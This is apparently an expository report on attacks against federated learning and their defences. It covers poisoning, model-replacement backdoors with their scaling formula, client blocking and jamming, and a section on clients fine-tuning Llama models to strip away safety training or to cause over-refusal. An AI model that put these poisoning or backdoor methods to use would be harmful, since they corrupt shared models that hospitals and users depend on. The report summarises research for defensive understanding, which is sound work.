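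In FLTrust, the exception in the table, the server keeps a small clean dataset, computes its own update from it, and compares the direction of each participant's update with that of its own. An update that points the same way as the server's gets full weight, one at an angle of 60 degrees gets half, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none. The server also rescales all updates to the length of its own. When the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust lost about one point of accuracy, while Krum lost about 35 points.

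The keyboard company could collect a clean dataset by paying volunteers to type. The hospitals would have to give the server's operator real scans that represent all ten of them, but they chose federated learning to avoid sharing scans. If the dataset left out scans from the children's hospital, the server would again misclassify that hospital's updates as hostile.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who poison some rounds and behave honestly in others to earn trust. Against them, a rule that always discards two updates removes honest ones when fewer than two are poisoned and lets poisoned ones through when there are more. The paper's defence instead needs at least two clients known to be honest, which it uses as reference points. It groups the updates by similarity, keeps the group that matches the reference clients, and tries to reconnect honest outliers to it.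 The keyboard company could use its own test phones as reference clients, but the hospitals would have to agree on which two members to trust, and an intruder would then have good reason to target one of those two.

Coordinated attackers can also defeat MUD-HoG, a defence that tracks each client's past updates. In tests by Shaaban and colleagues, such attackers reduced a digit-recognition model's accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then added their own detector, which uses a client's history to estimate what an honest update from it would be. The detector found the malicious clients, and the server rebuilt the model to about 90% accuracy with at least 20 times less computation than training from scratch. The researchers designed both the attack and the detector, so nobody has yet shown how the detector performs against attackers who prepare for it.

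The detector also needs an archive of individual updates, which a thief could use for gradient inversion. If the server deletes updates after each round, or never sees them because of secure aggregation, the detector has no history to check. The median and Krum also conflict with secure aggregation, since the server can't sort or compare updates it can't see.

### Dropping chosen clients

An attacker on the network can make the model worse without sending any update. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls a router or another part of the network path and blocks updates from selected clients. The attacker wants the model to fail on one class of inputs, such as texts about companies. Only some clients have examples of that class, so the attacker selects from those.

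Encryption hides the updates but not who takes part. The attacker joins the training as an ordinary client to receive the shared model, and after each round tests it on examples of the target class. If $f_t$ is the model after round $t$, $D^*$ is the set of test examples and $\ell$ is the loss, the improvement is

$$L_t = \ell(f_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(f_t, D^*)$$

The attacker credits each round's fall in loss to every client in that round and averages each client's credits over time. Suppose the loss falls by 0.4 in a round with clients A and B, doesn't change in a round with B and C, and falls by 0.3 in a round with A and C. The averages are 0.35 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.15 for C, so A probably holds the important data, and the attacker blocks A from then on.

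In one experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort encyclopaedia articles into 14 categories, with the server picking ten clients per round. Fifteen of the clients held articles from the category the attacker was targeting. When the attacker could read the updates, blocking five clients cut accuracy on that category from 87% to 17%. Accuracy fell to 22% with encryption and to 32% with secure aggregation. Severi and colleagues treat the attacker as equally well informed in these two cases, so the difference is probably due to chance. Encryption made it harder to choose which clients to block, but the attacker still identified about ten of the 15 within 30 rounds.

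Which clients an attacker blocks matters far more than how many. On another category in the same data, accuracy was 53% without an attack, 54% after the attacker blocked five random clients, and 6% after the attacker blocked five selected clients with encryption in use. In a test with pictures of clothing, an attacker who could watch only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by 43% of its original value.

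The server can use the same calculation to defend itself. It identifies the clients that help most with the target class and doubles their chance of selection, so those the attacker has missed take part more often. Accuracy on the target class rose to 96% or 97% in all three cases, higher than before the attack, because the class had been under-represented from the start. When the attacker also sent poisoned updates, accuracy fell to zero, but selecting the helpful clients more often and limiting the size of updates brought it back to between 93% and 95%. For this defence, the server must know or guess which class is under attack and have examples of it.

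Neither of the report's two invented systems matches this experiment. A phone joins too few rounds for an attacker to build a record of it. All ten hospitals join every round, so the calculation would give each the same credit and an attacker could not use it to tell them apart. But an attacker often doesn't need the calculation. Anyone can find out which hospital specialises in a rare disease, and a government that controls a region's internet connection could block every phone there to keep the local language out of the keyboard model, a motive that Severi and colleagues suggest.

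### Jamming

Clients that communicate by radio are open to jamming, in which an attacker transmits noise on their frequency. In *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Shi and Sagduyu (2022) simulated ten sensors that learn to tell two types of radio signal apart. Without an attack, the model reached 94.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell as low as 84.8% when the attacker jammed one sensor's messages to the server, and as low as 63.1% when the attacker jammed the server's messages to one sensor.

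Jamming the server's messages does more harm because the sensor keeps training. It never receives the new shared model, so it continues from its own old one and sends the result to the server, which averages it with the others. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging models trained from different starting points can produce a bad model, and the jammed sensor sends a model with a different starting point in every round. The jamming therefore has the effect of a poisoning attack, even though the sensor is honest. The server could prevent this by rejecting updates based on an old model, but it would then lose that sensor's data.

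The damage depends on which sensor the attacker jams. Jamming the sensor with the best local model did the most damage, while jamming a randomly chosen one left accuracy at 95.1%. Jamming certain sensors even improved the shared model. The attacker also had to keep jamming the same sensor, since switching between two left accuracy at 93.5%. These results come from one small simulated network. Because the attacker must be physically near the devices, jamming is a greater danger to sensors on one site than to phones across a country.

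### Dropouts and the threshold for secure aggregation

Clients also drop out without any attack, when a battery runs low or a connection fails. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that malicious clients can imitate these dropouts by withdrawing at critical moments, and that the model becomes biased if the missing clients have unusual data.

In the earlier example, updates from all three hospitals raised the predicted stay from 2 days to 2.25, closer to the true average of 2.5. If hospital C is missing, the server has only A's update of +1.0 from 100 patients and B's of −0.5 from 300. Their weighted average is −0.125, so the prediction falls to 1.875 days, even though both updates are honest and the server's arithmetic is correct.

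With secure aggregation, training stops if fewer than a set minimum of clients remain, because the server cannot unmask the sum and loses the round. A higher minimum protects the clients' data better but makes training easier to interrupt. If the ten hospitals set the minimum at seven, an attacker can stop training by flooding the connections of any four, without attacking the server. With a minimum of four, the attacker would have to cut off seven hospitals, but four dishonest hospitals could then help the server unmask the others' data.

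Newer protocols quantify this trade-off. In *NOMAI* (2026), a committee of clients helps with the computation. Suppose the committee must withstand $t$ corrupt members and each share of a secret carries $l$ values. With $d = t + l - 1$, the committee needs $2d + 1 + D$ members to tolerate $D$ missing ones. For $t = 10$, $l = 1$ and $D = 5$, that is 26 members. If corrupt members may also deviate from the protocol, the committee needs $2d + 1 + 2D$ members, or 31, and even then the method for handling dropouts does not correct false shares.

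*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) tested a protocol that can correct some of them. Its devices worked in groups of six, and the server recovered every round as long as

$$2e + s \le 3$$

where $e$ is the number of devices in a group that send false shares and $s$ is the number that drop out. One false sender and one dropout are within the limit, but a second dropout exceeds it. A malicious device therefore does more damage by lying than by going silent.

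### Differences from a DDoS attack

A poisoned update is no larger than a normal one, so it causes no surge in traffic. Blocking five clients slightly reduces traffic. The damage depends on which clients' updates are missing.

Poisoning can also take effect much more slowly than a DDoS flood. In the 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, attackers needed the whole run to lower the accuracy of a model protected by norm bounding by less than five points. At the pace of Google's Japanese-language model, 5,000 rounds would take about two months. The model would keep improving for much of that time, but less than it would without the attack.

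The operator of a website knows how many requests it normally answers, but the keyboard company doesn't know how accurate a new model should be. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82%. The company would assume that this was the best its data allowed.

Overall accuracy can almost completely hide a loss in one class. In the experiment with encyclopaedia articles, accuracy on the target category fell by 65 points under encryption. Averaged over 14 categories of equal size, that loss is less than five points, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 92%. Someone who checked only the overall figure might attribute the drop to poorly chosen settings.

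The ten hospitals could look for a poisoner by retraining the model without each member in turn and comparing the results, which would take ten extra training runs. If the model improved without a hospital, that hospital might be malicious, or its patients might just differ from those at the other hospitals.

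## Hidden behaviour planted in the model

Retraining without one hospital can reveal that it poisoned the model only if the model then measurably improves. An attacker who wants the model to fail on a few chosen inputs can leave its accuracy on everything else intact, so the finished model still passes its tests. The attack doesn't take scans out of a hospital, as a data breach would, or disrupt training, as a DDoS attack could.

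### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model wrong about one kind of input. Suppose a compromised hospital labels every scan of a rare tumour as healthy, and the shared model learns to miss that tumour. If 200 of the 10,000 test scans show it and the model misses all of them, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. A tester who checked those 200 scans separately would see the failure.

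A backdoor adds a condition that only the attacker knows. The compromised hospital puts a small bright square in the corner of some tumour scans and labels them healthy, but labels its other scans correctly. The shared model learns to find the tumour unless the square, called the trigger, is present. None of the 10,000 test scans contains the trigger, so accuracy doesn't change, even on the 200 tumour scans. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the square onto a patient's scan, for example by tampering with the scanner's software.

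Some backdoors are triggered by features that occur naturally, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the input. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called these semantic backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In the keyboard app, such a backdoor could suggest a brand name when a user types an ordinary phrase. A semantic backdoor with a common enough trigger differs little from targeted poisoning, and some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

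Researchers judge a backdoor by the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and by its backdoor accuracy, also called the attack success rate. Backdoor accuracy is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker wants both measures to be high.

### How one update can replace the model

An attacker can try to plant a backdoor by training on a mix of ordinary and triggered examples and sending the resulting update, but this works poorly in federated learning because the server averages the update with many updates from honest participants, and later rounds erase most of what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced a stronger method called model replacement, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model that still does its main task well, then enlarges the update so that averaging shrinks it back to the right size.

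Let $w_t$ be the current shared model and $w^*$ the attacker's model. There are $n$ clients in total, and the server picks $m$ of them in each round and computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

where $u_i$ is a client's update. Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the combined update moves the model. An attacker among the $m$ clients sends

$$u = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

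The server multiplies the attacker's update by $\eta/n$, which cancels the attacker's scaling factor of $n/\eta$, and adding the remaining $w^* - w_t$ to $w_t$ gives $w^*$. The server also adds the honest updates, but when training is nearly finished they are small and point in different directions, so they mostly cancel each other out.

Suppose all 100 clients take part, $\eta$ is 1, and the model has one parameter, currently 2. The attacker wants it to be 2.3, so it sends an update of 100 × 0.3 = 30. If the 99 honest updates add up to 0.4, the parameter becomes 2 + 30.4/100 = 2.304. The infected phone that sent +8,000 in an earlier example used the same arithmetic to ruin a model, but with model replacement the model still works as well as before on ordinary inputs.

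Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to multiply the malicious update by 100 in both of their experiments. This factor is the number of clients divided by the server learning rate, which were 100 and 1 for the image classifier and about 80,000 and 800 for the word predictor. A single malicious update raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor accuracy then declined as honest clients continued training, but even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", lasted for more than 20 rounds.

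An attacker who controls several clients gets more chances to take part. With eight of the 80,000 clients, the attacker achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. An attacker who poisoned only the training data needed far more clients. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be 2,000.

A limit on the size of updates blocks the one-round version of the attack. If the difference between the two models has length 0.5, the attacker has to send an update of length 50. A server with a limit of 1 shrinks that update to a fiftieth, and the model moves only a fiftieth of the way. The attacker then needs many rounds, and honest clients undo some of the change in between. With secure aggregation, the server can't measure individual updates, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that theirs are within the limit.

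Some researchers doubt that real attackers would use model replacement. Chen and colleagues left enlarged updates out of their tests because enlarging them can noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes the method as less realistic in practical systems. But an attacker at one of the ten hospitals needs it less than an attacker on a phone does. The hospital takes part in every round, so the attacker can plant a backdoor gradually with updates of normal size.

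### The dispute over rare triggers

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that simple defences largely stop model replacement, which had appeared a year earlier. They trained a model on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

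The backdoor became less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Even with an attacker in every round, limiting each update to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model made that limit more effective. All four researchers did this work at Google, which operates Gboard.

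Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, used triggers that honest clients almost never have in their data. They trained models to label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines' colours as trucks and to classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Honest training corrects mistakes on the data that honest clients hold, so it does little to remove a backdoor that affects only inputs they lack. The attackers also limited the size of their updates by pulling their model back to the permitted distance from the shared one whenever it moved too far during training.

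When 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, these backdoors survived limits on update size, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. Attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest clients with unusual data, and would remove the children's hospital in the earlier example.

The design of a word predictor helps explain why rare triggers last. In the model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and of these, each client changed only the ones for words in its own text. Few clients therefore change the parameters for trigger words that people rarely type.

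Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case, though a particular backdoor may still be found. They did not claim that their attacks could defeat every defence.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Sun and colleagues tested a backdoor that honest clients had the data to correct, while Wang and colleagues chose backdoors that honest clients could not easily correct. Few people encounter a rare trigger, so the harm falls on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting. At the hospitals, patients with a rare disease would be one such group.

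Simple size limits may also protect a keyboard less well than an image classifier. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a size limit of 10 reduced backdoor accuracy on small photographs from 90% to 26%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On three next-word tasks, the same limit left backdoor accuracy between about 60% and 70%.

### Making a backdoor last

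A backdoor is useless if honest clients' updates erase it before the model is released. *Neurotoxin* (2022) makes a backdoor last longer by changing mainly the parameters that honest clients seldom change. In one test, its backdoor lasted 70 rounds, compared with 17 for an ordinary one. When the attacker took part in only every other round, it lasted 51 rounds, compared with 11.

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that anticipates honest clients' future updates. The attacker uses its own data to simulate several rounds of honest training, then chooses an update whose backdoor should still work afterwards. In a test that limited the size of updates, 100 of 20,000 updates were malicious, all within the first 500 rounds. Backdoor accuracy at the end of training was 60%, compared with 20% for the older method. The attack did not defeat other defences,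 but Wen and colleagues focused on size limits because industry uses them widely.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Errors in code and unrealistic tests have made some published attacks look stronger than they are. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image, when a real attacker would have to add it before. One attack used pixel values that no real image can have, and it became much weaker once they corrected this. *Neurotoxin*'s tests used the same data to train and measure the backdoor.

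Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, the range they consider practical. The server picked clients at random and used plain averaging with no defence, and the clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Chen and colleagues averaged backdoor accuracy over the last tenth of training rather than reporting only the final round.

Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text, but results on tabular data varied widely. On Texas100, a collection of hospital records, the rare-input attack worked consistently while three others stayed weak. On shopping records, an attack that splits the trigger among several clients did well at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same proportion, which an operator would notice. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker.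 Chen and colleagues concluded that backdoors are a real threat but much less reliable than earlier studies suggested.

An attacker can split a backdoor's trigger among several malicious clients. If the trigger is a square, for example, each of four clients trains on one quarter of it, and the attacker uses the whole square on the finished model. Splitting is often said to make backdoors stronger and harder to detect. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers all using the full one. The studies usually compared it with a single attacker, so they couldn't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of adding attackers.

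In 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and helped most when the pieces were in the corners of the image. The number of clients an attacker controls therefore matters more than how they divide the trigger, at least for image classifiers under plain averaging.

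Models trained on pieces of a split trigger usually responded to a single piece almost as strongly as to the full trigger, with a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate. For models trained on the full trigger, the figure was 19%. An attacker could therefore use one small piece, which a defence tested only against the full trigger might miss.

In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with the same customers. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) compared backdoor attacks in this setting under the same conditions and found that these, too, were less successful than their inventors had reported. The attacks could also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

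### Weakening the safety training of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model, and some of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few clients could undo that training.

In one experiment, ten clients, seven honest and three malicious, fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, over 100 rounds. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients per round. The malicious clients trained normally and did not enlarge their updates, but their training data consisted of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, taken from a public safety dataset or generated with another language model.

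*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and proposed a different defence. The table shows a safety score based on another model's judgement of the answers to harmful requests, with higher scores being safer. All rows use the same source of honest conversations and the same public dataset for the attack.

| Study | Malicious clients | Server's method | Safety score |
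|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | Average | 66.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | 30% | Average | 26.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | 30% | Krum | 27.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | 30% | Average, then new safety training | 84.2 |
| Tao and colleagues | None | Average | 75.8 |
| Tao and colleagues | 30% | Average | 14.8 |
| Tao and colleagues | 30% | Multi-Krum | 20.6 |
| Tao and colleagues | 30% | Average weighted by a classifier | 77.1 |

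In the test by Ye and colleagues, the model's helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14, so an operator who tested only ordinary requests would not have noticed the attack. When a language model generated the attack data, the safety score fell further, to 11.4. None of the six existing defences they tried helped much. They attribute this to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary requests in detail, malicious clients teach it to answer harmful ones in detail, and both change the parameters in similar ways. In one test, Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

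Ye and colleagues therefore stopped trying to identify the attackers and repaired the finished model instead. The server fine-tuned it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some with ordinary requests and some with harmful requests and safe answers. When a separate language model wrote the examples, the repaired model was safer than the model trained without attackers. The safety score was lower, at 72.9, when the model being repaired wrote the examples itself, and 44.2 when they came from an existing dataset.

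This repair works because the server's operator knows which behaviour to restore. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, since the model misbehaves on harmful requests in general and a standard safety test reveals the misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved only after a secret phrase, the operator would not know which examples to write.

Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier can tell malicious updates from honest ones. Their finding and that of Ye and colleagues can both hold, because Ye and colleagues looked for natural groups among the updates, whereas Tao and colleagues trained their classifier beforehand on labelled updates. The classifier needs training examples that resemble the real attack, and it needs access to each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. The best version also requires each client to compute an additional update just for the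 check, which a malicious client could presumably falsify too.

Malicious clients can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), some of the ten clients trained on refusals about one topic, and the shared model began to refuse questions about it. The refusal rate rose with the share of malicious clients. A safety test might miss this attack because such tests usually count a refusal as safe.

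*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in centrally trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the attacker needed no more documents. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

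The experiments do not show that this also holds for federated learning. In centralised training, the poisoned documents go straight into the training data, whereas in federated learning the server must first select the client that holds them, and it then averages that client's update with others and may limit the update's size. If the result did hold, a small percentage of malicious clients would be less reassuring, because a large federation could still contain enough of them.

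### The comparison with compromised software

Software supply-chain attacks, such as the one on SolarWinds, are the closest familiar equivalent to a backdoored shared model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 incident involving PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, in which a compromised component let attackers steal login keys. Users had installed the component through a channel they trusted.

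If an attacker uses one phone to plant a backdoor in the keyboard model during training, the company itself delivers it to all one million phones with the next release, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any of them.

The usual remedies for compromised software are less useful here. Engineers can find the malicious lines in a program's source code and release a version without them, but a model has no such lines because its behaviour depends on many parameters acting together. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The server may have saved earlier versions, but its operator doesn't know which are clean. Retraining to remove a backdoor can cost far more than a software patch.

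Engineers can sometimes check a program for tampering by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the copy they shipped. Two honest training runs can produce different parameters, so a difference between models doesn't prove tampering. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists this randomness, and the fact that a model can have several parents, among the reasons conventional supply-chain defences are insufficient for AI. The keyboard model has up to 1,000 contributors in every round, and the company can't inspect the data behind any of their updates.

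Developers can digitally sign a model, as they do a program. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that checks signatures on models and datasets when a computer loads them. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, also supports signing, although *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes adoption as limited. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since its owner signed it. Checking it would reveal that a criminal had replaced the keyboard model on a download server. It would not reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the company itself would sign the backdoored model, as SolarWinds did with its altered program.

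Safer file formats have a similar limit. They can stop a model file from running hidden code when someone opens it, but they don't change what the model has learned.

### Evidence of attacks on real systems

All the attacks on federated learning described in this section took place in experiments. Chen and colleagues use the phrase "in the wild" in their title, but they also worked with simulated clients and document no attack on a production system. A search of research papers found no documented case either, though it did not cover news reports or incident databases. By contrast, Verizon counts data breaches in the thousands, and Cloudflare counts DDoS attacks in the millions.

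The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only IBM's and Alibaba's include a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Seven support differential privacy, which usually includes a limit on update size, so some operators may have blocked an attack without noticing. Others may have released a model with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Even if someone has triggered one, a keyboard user who sees an odd suggestion will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

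## What standard security controls catch and miss

An operator's ordinary security tools would probably not detect a poisoned update or a backdoor, because they inspect connections, accounts, files and software, not what an update does to a model. They do block many of the routes an attacker could use to get into a position to attack.

| Control | Federated attack it stops | Attack it leaves | Reason |
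|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | An outsider's connection to the training server | A false update from a member | Members have to be able to connect |
| Encryption in transit | Reading or altering updates on the network | Gradient inversion by the server, blocking of chosen clients | The server decrypts updates, and addresses stay visible |
| Encryption at rest | Gradient inversion from a stolen disk | Gradient inversion on the running server | The running server holds the keys |
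| Authentication | Updates sent by an outsider in a hospital's name | A false update from the real hospital | A login proves only identity |
| Data-loss prevention | Copying of scans or patient lists | Gradient inversion | An update contains no recognisable record |
| Intrusion detection | A break-in that would expose or alter updates | Poisoning and backdoors | A false update follows the normal protocol |
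| Traffic filtering | A flood that interrupts training | Poisoning and backdoors | False and honest updates are the same size |
| Patching | Takeover of a machine through a known flaw | Gradient inversion, poisoning | Both use the training process as designed |
| Vetting of insiders | Some deliberate attacks by staff | Attacks through an honest person's infected machine | Vetting examines people, not machines |

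### Controls that inspect connections and files

The company that runs the hospitals' server can set its firewall to accept connections only from ten known addresses, so a stranger cannot use a stolen password from anywhere else. The keyboard company cannot write such a short list, because its million phones connect from home networks everywhere. In both systems, the firewall still lets through false updates from members.

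Traffic filters measure volume, so they miss a false update of normal size. The server can stop a phone from counting twice in a round by refusing its second update. But if the company blocks a range of addresses to end a flood, it can distort the model, because legitimate phones in that range drop out of training and the model learns less from their users.

Data-loss prevention tools search outgoing messages for sensitive data, such as patient numbers or copies of known files. In the earlier example, the patient's record was (2, 5) and the hospital sent the gradients (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3. Searching those gradients for the record finds nothing, but the server can recover it by dividing the first gradient by the second. The tool also cannot flag the transfer as suspicious, because the hospital has agreed to send gradients every round. It can still catch an employee trying to email the scans,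 and on the server it might flag someone copying archived updates to a laptop.

Encryption in transit keeps someone on the network from reading or changing updates on the way. In experiments by Severi and colleagues, it did little against an attacker who blocked selected clients and needed to know only who was taking part. Encryption at rest protects saved updates if a thief takes the disk or a backup. It doesn't protect them from someone who controls the running server, who can use its keys as the training program does.

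An intrusion detection system compares activity with known attacks or with normal behaviour. It could flag an administrator's login from an unfamiliar country, or a program that opens every saved update. It has much less evidence to examine when the problem lies in a client's data. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, notes that conventional monitoring is less effective when the server cannot see the raw data. If a central database held all the scans, an engineer who noticed that the model was missing tumours could open the training scans and find that someone had labelled scans showing tumours as healthy. The operator of a federated server would have to ask each hospital to check its own scans.

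Each hospital can therefore protect its own training data in ways that the server cannot. To counter targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues recommend ordinary access controls, checks on the data, and records of where it came from. A hospital could allow only two radiologists to change labels and could log every change. That would hinder a criminal who had broken in with a receptionist's account. The other nine hospitals would have to trust that it enforced these rules, and the medical-imaging review notes that participants follow security protocols unevenly.

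### Identity, device attestation and zero trust

In a cross-silo system, authentication usually relies on certificates. Each hospital has a private key, and the server checks that the hospital's messages were signed with it. An outsider without the key cannot send an update in the hospital's name, and one hospital cannot pose as several. But if a criminal controls the hospital's training computer, that computer will sign the criminal's updates too.

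Device attestation lets a phone prove the state of its software as well as its identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the phone's hardware. Before the phone joins a training round, the server sends it a random number. The hardware signs a statement that contains the number and a fingerprint of the keyboard app, and that reports whether anyone has tampered with the operating system. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old statement from a clean phone.

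Attestation blocks attacks in which one computer poses as hundreds of phones, because an emulator has no manufacturer's key. The attacker has to buy or infect real phones, and malware that alters the app or the operating system should change the signed statement. But a phone with genuine software can still supply false data. An attacker could buy 100 phones and have a machine type the same advertising phrase into each. The genuine app would then turn the phrase into updates.

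Operators can also attest the training program, which means the server checks what code a client ran before accepting its update. Daly and colleagues describe how Intel's OpenFL can do this by running the training in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the client's processor. At a hospital, this would prevent model replacement, because the approved program does not multiply its update by 100. A compromised hospital could still poison the data by giving the approved program tumour scans labelled as healthy. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning needed far more clients than model replacement did.

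Security teams may reply that they already distrust participants. Under zero trust, a widely used approach, no user or machine gets access just for being inside the network. The system checks identity, device state and permissions for each request. Insider-threat programmes add background checks, limits on what each employee can open, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Suppose a compromised hospital has relabelled its tumour scans and trains an update on them. Its certificate is valid, its computer has the latest patches, and it sends the one update its contract allows in round 12. A zero-trust system should approve the request because it meets every condition the system checks, but the system doesn't check whether the scans were labelled correctly.

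Insider-threat monitoring comes closer because it tracks what people do with their access. A hospital can check a nurse's use of records against a description of proper use, but the server has no such description for updates. Vetting is also limited, because the company that runs the server can check its own engineers and require two of them to approve any change to the training program, but it does not employ the hospitals' staff and cannot interview a million phone owners.

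One principle of zero trust does carry over to federated learning. Security teams give each account only the access it needs, and a federated server can likewise limit the size of each client's updates so that the client has only as much influence over the model as honest training needs.

### Flaws in federated learning software

Federated learning also runs on ordinary software, which has the usual flaws. Banks have used NVIDIA FLARE, a toolkit for federated learning between institutions, to train fraud detection models. In April 2026, NVIDIA fixed three flaws in the toolkit with version 2.7.2, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026).

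The most serious vulnerability was in the Dashboard, the part of FLARE that manages users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-100* (2026) rates it 9.8 out of 10. An attacker without an account could bypass its permission checks, then gain further privileges, change data or run code. Someone who can alter the list of users might also be able to enrol a fake hospital, which would defeat any defence that relies on an honest majority.

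Another flaw was in FOBS, the format FLARE uses to pack objects for sending. An attacker could send a specially made message and run code on the machine that unpacked it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) scores this flaw 8.8. The attacker needs network access and only low user privileges, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA FLARE SDK FOBS Deserialization CVE-2026-24186* (2026). An intruder at a member hospital may well have both. Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, which let a remote user read any file on the system. No public exploit for it was available when that notice appeared.

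Unpacking received data is a recurring weakness. FLARE had a similar flaw in 2022, which INCIBE's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) rates 9.8. It came from pickle, a Python format that can contain code for the receiving computer to run. vantage6, another federated framework, also used pickle by default until version 4.0.0. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) rates that flaw only 5.5, partly because an attacker needs high privileges. A federated server has to unpack data from other organisations' machines in every round, which gives an attacker many chances to exploit such a flaw. Two searches found no published vulnerability in Flower, another popular framework, but that may only be because fewer people have looked.

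An ordinary break-in can turn an honest server into a malicious one. If a criminal controls one of the ten hospitals and the company that runs the server has not yet installed version 2.7.2, the criminal can run code on the server when it unpacks their FOBS message. The criminal may then be able to read the other nine hospitals' updates, send out a model whose parameters separate their patients' records, or replace the shared model. Any protections the hospitals chose on the assumption that the server was honest-but-curious would no longer hold.

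The criminal may not need gradient inversion. If the hospitals' computers unpack the same kind of message from the server, the criminal could use the flaw to run code on them and copy the scans directly. That would be an ordinary data breach, and a patch would prevent it.

### Why hiding updates makes poisoning harder to detect

Even with patches and passwords in place, the server still has to decide whether to trust clients' updates. Robust aggregation rules do this by comparing the updates, but secure aggregation is designed to keep the server from seeing them.

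In an earlier example, five clients sent 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and −99. A server that sees these values can discard −99. With secure aggregation, it sees only their sum, −94.6. It can detect that something is wrong and discard the round, but it can't identify which client to exclude, so the attacker can spoil the next round as well. If the attacker sends −1 instead, the sum is 3.4, and the server may not detect the attack.

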